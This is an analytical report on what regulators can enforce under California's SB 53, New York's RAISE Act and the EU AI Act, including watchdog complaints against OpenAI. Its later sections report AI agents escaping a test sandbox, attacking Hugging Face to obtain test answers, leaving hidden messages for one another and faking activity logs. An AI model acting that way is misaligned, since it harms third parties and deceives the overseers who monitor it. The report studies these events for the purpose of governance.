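# What regulators can enforce under frontier AI transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union

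## What the three sets of rules require and who enforces them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at the leading edge of the technology, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one takes so much computing power that only a few companies attempt it. Three jurisdictions now have rules aimed at the worst harms these models might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping their developer's control. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The European Union has the AI Act of 2024 and a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties.

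The two American laws are disclosure-only laws, which require a developer to publish, report and follow its own safety documents but give no authority the power to approve or refuse a model. By contrast, a medicine manufacturer must submit its evidence and wait for a decision from a regulator that can refuse approval. Under SB 53, the company decides and documents which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them. The state can take action against it if the documents are missing or misleading, or if the company doesn't follow them.

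There is a case for letting companies design their own precautions, as SB 53 does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma: rules that come too early may lock in bad policy, rules that come too late may leave people exposed, and the companies hold much of the technical knowledge needed to judge the timing. SB 53 produces evidence for later laws. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less satisfied because developers mostly write the disclosures themselves and no law sets a standard that a model must meet before release. Both sides describe the statute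 correctly, but neither settles how much pressure a state can put on a developer when its only evidence is the developer's own documents.

### What enforcement takes

Enforcement leverage is an authority's ability to change what a developer does, through penalties, orders, investigations or exposure. It depends on four conditions. The law must impose a duty definite enough that a developer could breach it. Someone outside the responsible team must be able to detect the breach. An authority must have the legal power to act on what it learns. And the sanction must be severe enough that the developer would rather comply.

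Suppose a developer's published plan promises a biological-weapons test before every release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. In California, SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with their own plans, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. But the attorney general first has to find out about the violation. If the published report obscures the missing test and no employee reports it, the duty, the power to sue and the penalty have no effect. Aqweak penalty could also make enforcement ineffective, since a company might decide that the fine costs less than the delay.

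### Which developers the rules cover

California and New York use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving work out of the original training run. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

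Most of the duties, and all of the main penalties, apply to large frontier developers. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis written just before the bill passed. A start-up with little revenue that trains an enormous model must still publish a basic report on it, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each state names only large frontier developers, so these laws give the start-up duties without a matching fine.

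The compute threshold will become outdated as training runs grow. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the coverage by regulation.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, once training has used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Act has no revenue test, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

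### California's duties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's alert, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), is built around the frontier AI framework, a safety plan that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish".

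The framework has to cover ten topics. Four concern assessing and reducing risk: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow from testing, the review of those mitigations before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of outside assessors. Another four concern the developer's own operations, including the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its response to incidents, its internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The developer must also explain how it draws on national and international standards and when it will revise the framework.

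The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but does not dictate the approach. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers have only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company can therefore choose a high danger threshold and still have a framework that covers every required topic. However, it cannot lawfully publish one plan and follow another.

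Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

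A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can provide this information in a system card, the technical document they often already issue with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years.

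Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large frontier developers send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, Cal OES, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The default is every three months, though the developer may specify another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

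- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

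If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential reporting portal, which the public can also use.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The law gives whistleblower protection to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue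 for the penalty.

### New York's version

The original version of New York's law was stricter. In late 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the California act with the RAISE bill then awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. That bill would have prohibited the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that made those changes law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article with a text that closely follows California's. It removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowers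 the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The framework and transparency-report duties in California and New York are nearly identical. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls them identical, but New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. Nobody has litigated the difference, but New York's wording could help its attorney general argue that a vague framework does not comply.

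New York defines a critical safety incident in California's words but gives developers only 72 hours to report one, starting when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office inside the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A developer needs that office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. Large developers pay for the office through a pro rata assessment. The office can also make rules, and the codified section, New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable general power, only the right to designate federal rules as an accepted substitute for state incident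 reporting.

New York's law is narrower than California's SB 53 in two ways. It has no whistleblower chapter, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such territorial limit.

Illinois has since joined them with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act uses the same definition of a reportable incident and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

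### Europe, a partial member of the group

The European Union's regime is only partly limited to disclosure. Its code of practice is voluntary, but the binding law behind it gives regulators stronger powers.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate is the main difference from the American laws, because it binds a developer regardless of what the developer commits to in its own safety plan.

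The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, much like the American kind, and to submit a report on each model with systemic risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The code also sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm. Much of this information goes only to the AI Office, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that declines to sign is still bound by the Act and must show compliance by other adequate means.

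The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
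| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What developers must publish | Frontier AI framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Summary of training content; for signatories of the code, safety summaries where necessary |
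| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Office within DFS | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the DFS office for disclosure statements | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Penalty ceiling | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
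| Can anyone stop a release? | No express power | No express power | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### The powers the American laws leave out

Neither state law creates a licence, though New York's comes closest. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at the DFS office. The statement's listed contents are the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, with nothing about whether its models are safe. The New York State Senate text lets the office prescribe the form and demand further information, but gives it no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 over a full year.

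Neither law requires prior approval. A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, but no official has to read the report before the model is released. Both statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for months without having to publish a report on it, although its framework must address internal use and it must send confidential risk summaries to the state.

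Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's act expressly authorizes any official to order a developer to stop training a model or take one offline. The attorney general's remedy under each act is a civil penalty for a breach that has already happened. SB 53 provides for court injunctions only in its whistleblower chapter, which lets an employee ask a judge to stop retaliation. Both acts leave other laws in place, so an attorney general may be able to seek a court order under those laws.

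California has considered stricter rules than those in SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it, and to undergo annual independent audits. Early versions of SB 53 required audits from 2030 and set a $10 million penalty ceiling, but both provisions were removed before passage. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on kill switches, mandatory independent verification and auditors embedded in the companies. Making any of these law would require a new bill, and California bills ordinarily take effect the following January.

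## How a developer's own safety plan becomes enforceable

Several AI companies published safety plans before any law required it. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature called this an industry best practice, but added that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Under SB 53, companies still write their own plans, but they can be penalized for breaking them.

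### From a published plan to a penalty

The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Once a large frontier developer has published a framework, the requirement to "implement" and "comply with" it makes its contents legally binding. A company that promises a particular test must run it, but a competitor whose framework doesn't mention the test has no such duty. Anyone can compare each new model's transparency report with the developer's framework and look for gaps.

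The penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The clause does not require the attorney general to show that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to violate its framework. The separate ban on "a materially false or misleading statement" applies to what the company says about its risks and its compliance.

That ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so sincere but careless assurances remain punishable. Lawmakers added the exception late in the bill's passage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text does not specify who must prove good faith.

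The exception applies only to statements. If a company honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement is excused, but skipping the safeguard is still a breach on the plain words of the law. Honesty might lower the fine, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

### Where the duty gives way

Because SB 53 lists topics a plan must cover but sets no minimum standard of safety, the attorney general can hold a developer with a weak plan only to the weak commitments in it. Developers can also write discretion into their plans. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main internal policy on severe risks, does this in several clauses. If it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision. OpenAI may also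 lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. A company that weakened its safeguards under such a clause would still be following its framework.

A developer can revise its safety plan without anyone's consent. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish "a justification for that modification within 30 days", but the law sets no test for a good justification. A company could find during testing that a model crosses its danger threshold, raise the threshold, release the model and publish its reasons three weeks later. The reasons would have to be honest, since the false-statement rule covers them too. The attorney general might argue that the company had to follow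 the old version while it was still on the company's website, but SB 53 does not settle the point. A revision also shouldn't excuse an earlier breach, since the duty to comply applied at the time.

### The February 2026 complaint: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, when The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Private groups can't sue for the penalty under SB 53, so the accusation was an appeal to the attorney general and the public.

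The complaint relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two danger levels, High and Critical. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the listed requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model working against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released it without the required misalignment safeguards.

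OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the watchdog had misread the policy. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

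The Preparedness Framework partly supports both readings. The column that lists required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, but the column beside it, which explains the risk, describes models that escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Elsewhere OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked area, but that instruction is in the row on long-range autonomy, so it doesn't resolve the dispute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

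Even OpenAI's reading left open the factual question of how autonomous the model was. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and relied instead on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The card's other evidence is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for autonomous work. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release.

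OpenAI admitted in the system card that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If such a report was required, that admission is strong evidence of a breach. The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments that a safeguards report can make. OpenAI could therefore have argued in a report that the model lacked autonomy, instead of treating that as a reason not to need one.

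A false-statement charge would be harder to prove. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the weaknesses in its tests on the day of release, so a court could well find that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint is not known to have led to a penalty.

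The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but saw room for dispute, because one route to the Critical level requires a model to find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack would qualify.

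### A duty that became narrower

The note in the system card is also a documented case of a developer loosening its framework in 2026. The list of requirements had called for misalignment safeguards whenever a model with High cyber capability went into large-scale internal use. After the note, OpenAI required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it could not yet measure reliably. OpenAI calls the note a clarification and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the policy.

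If the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a paragraph deep inside a system card probably does not meet that requirement. If the note only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. A developer therefore has good reason to call any change a clarification, and SB 53 provides no way to test that label short of a lawsuit.

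### The September 2026 complaint: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's code of practice. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger for each kind except harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory.

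Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project's second complaint alleged at least three violations, covering the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier in any of the four categories or included an assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI told Forlini that the newer document explains how the company's practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

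That answer works better for some categories than for others. In cybersecurity, the Frontier Governance Framework defines Tier 3 in almost the same words that the older policy uses for Critical. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it is Tier 3, so the missing label looks like a formality. The older policy's biological and chemical levels match the new tiers just as closely. But the older policy has no equivalent for loss of control as a whole, only a category for AI self-improvement that overlaps with it. The complaint is strongest on this omission, which came in the same months as the Hugging Face attack.

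OpenAI can argue that it never promised a tier for every model. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". But OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

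If OpenAI assessed loss of control as a catastrophic risk under its framework, SB 53 required it to summarize that assessment in the transparency report. If it made no such assessment, it has to explain why one was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable model. An attorney general could plead both alternatives and use the company's internal records to find out which is true.

This complaint, too, is not known to have led to a penalty. The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 was written to penalize both kinds of conduct, but the suit's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute.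 Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports claims under those older laws.

### One risk, two promises

To see the effect of wording, suppose a developer gives its whole research staff a powerful unreleased model that might tamper with the systems that monitor it. The developer's framework could address this risk in the specific language of OpenAI's older policy or in the general language of its newer one.

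The specific promise, taken from the Preparedness Framework, is that a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards of a set standard against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. An attorney general would have to prove that:

- the model had High cyber capability
- the internal use was large-scale
- safeguards of the required standard were missing

The company's own rating would normally establish the capability. Access records would show how many people and systems used the model, but the company could dispute whether that use was "large-scale" because the term has no numerical threshold. OpenAI's procedure calls for a written report on whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the state could demand that report. If none existed, the company's main remaining argument would be that the promise meant something else, as OpenAI argued in February. SB 53 requires courts to construe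 the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That might help the state, but the requirement applies to the statute, not to a company's own document.

OpenAI's general promise, in its Frontier Governance Framework, is to implement "appropriate safety mitigations". The framework covers internal use in only "some cases", so the attorney general would first have to show that this was one of them, and then that the company's precautions were not appropriate. SB 53 provides no standard for judging whether precautions are appropriate. The state would need expert witnesses to testify about what a careful developer does, and the company would reply that its own experts had reviewed the matter and disagreed. The state would probably win only in an extreme case, such as if the company had taken no precautions or internal messages showed that its own staff thought its precautions inadequate.

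A generally worded framework can still contain promises that are easy to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to running a set of evaluations before deployment and documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The attorney general can ask for that documentation, and if it doesn't exist, the company has broken its framework whether or not the model was safe. But these promises are about procedure, so a company can keep them even if its documented reasoning is poor.

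### Whether legal force shrinks the promises

One objection to this design is that it penalizes candour. A company can be sued for breaking any specific commitment in its framework, so a cautious lawyer will take specific commitments out. Johnston made a related point in February, when he told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The opposing argument is that voluntary promises were never worth much, and that the public learns more about what a company will do from a shorter list of binding ones.

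OpenAI's two policies are the best evidence so far that developers promise less in documents written to meet legal requirements. OpenAI wrote that it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and that it would keep using the older Preparedness Framework where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI said in its announcement that the new document applies "relevant parts" of its approach to specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework uses the same description of a dangerous cyber model but omits the promise to halt. By July, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement.

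OpenAI's legally designated plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers more risks than the older Preparedness Framework, but in softer language. The Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer plan starts at SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The newer plan also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's law only partly explains these changes, because OpenAI wrote the plan for the EU's code as well.

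It is also uncertain whether OpenAI has put its more specific promises out of the attorney general's reach. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, and the Preparedness Framework is plainly a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that the two policies "together describe" its practices. It also relied on the older policy in its answer to the September complaint, which makes it awkward to argue in court that this policy is merely voluntary. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 requires one framework and that it has clearly identified that document. Even if a court agreed, the false-statement rule would still apply to what OpenAI says about managing catastrophic risk under either policy.

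There is less evidence that legal force has made the remaining promises credible. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security controls. OpenAI appears to have kept its word at some sacrifice, but it was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and its promise to halt development dates from 2025, before SB 53 existed. The law more clearly affects how OpenAI answers its critics, because SB 53 makes the company answerable for saying it is confident in its compliance if that statement is materially misleading.

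This evidence supports the worry that developers will weaken their promises more than the hope that their promises will be credible, though it comes from a single company in the law's first year. A first successful penalty would give developers more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to word the next version of their safety plans loosely, because California sets no minimum standard.

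## How the state learns of a danger or a breach: incident reports, supervision and audits

Both of the Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI began with documents OpenAI had published. Reading published documents can't reveal a danger that appears inside a company before it releases anything. For those dangers, SB 53 relies mostly on the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to Cal OES.

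### What goes into an incident report

An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, lists four parts of the reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs, explain how it discovered the problem or describe what it has changed since. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it has no duty to.

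The developer also decides whether it has anything to report. If it concludes that an event falls outside the four categories, it files nothing, and Cal OES has no record it can use to check that decision.

Three of the four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or catastrophic damage has occurred. The state would probably hear about these events from hospitals, the police or the news before the 15-day deadline. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that governments would learn little new from a law limited to such cases. The state could get a warning before anyone is hurt only from reports in the fourth category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

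California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The act does not define that word, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its internal inquiry ended. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the 72-hour period can start once the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

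The reporting portal is open to the public, so the victim of an attack by another company's model could report it directly to Cal OES. Cal OES must review what developers submit, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### Who can read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, and New York has a similar exemption. A report might describe an unfixed security flaw, and developers would probably write less if competitors could request copies. But the exemptions prevent outsiders from checking whether developers report at all.

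Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. Cal OES must also give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, Cal OES may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

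Both states can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each federal report. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted that no such federal standard existed when New York finalized its law.

### Summaries of internal use

The internal-use summaries could warn the state earlier than incident reports, because developers must send them even when no harm has occurred. Developers often use their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

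The duty covers a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that hasn't done an assessment has nothing to summarize. Its framework must describe how it assesses this risk, and skipping a promised assessment would violate the framework. But the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to assess its models. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no minimum standard.

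SB 53 also requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets officials pass reports to lawmakers and federal agencies lists incident reports and employees' reports, but not these summaries. If a developer wrote in a summary that one of its internal models had begun tampering with the software that monitors it, Cal OES might not be able to show the summary to a federal agency with the expertise to assess the danger. New York's law expressly lets its office share such summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

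### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack.

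OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at hacking. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. They had no instruction to leave the environment or attack another company.

OpenAI later let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and the two published a report in late August. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, wrote that METR found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

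An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But the public learned of the breach from the two companies, and SB 53 may not have required either to disclose anything.

### Testing the breach against the four categories

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. (Only California's law was in force at the time.)

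The breach fits none of the three categories that require harm. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so the category for stolen or altered weights does not apply, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. Loss of control comes closest to describing what happened in ordinary terms, but it counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model can therefore escape its developer's test environment and break into another company without this being a reportable loss of control.

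The deception category is harder to rule out. It has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve the task. METR's later findings make the innocent explanation much less plausible, because faking an activity log is a way to deceive whoever monitors it.

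The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke this sort of deception, so KQED overstated it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met. OpenAI might reply that getting past technical barriers is close to what a hacking test is for.

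Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Nobody was hurt, the financial harm was limited, and most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the risk to some extent. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both on a smaller scale. An official could reasonably think that the breach made a much larger attack look more likely, though the act does not specify how large an increase is material.

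The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger after METR's findings than in July, though still uncertain. This test is a strange one to apply within 15 days, because a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or what the episode implies about future risk, yet an incident report is meant to tell the state that something needs investigating.

### Cal OES's defence of the threshold

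Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. METR's findings were not yet public then.

A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to have a threshold, because AI companies face the same phishing and stolen passwords as everyone else, and an office that received a report on each case could overlook the ones involving dangerous models. But the developer's own models carried out this attack, so it is a poor example of the routine incidents that a threshold should screen out.

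Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Committee chairs have no automatic access to the confidential reports. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the breach. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

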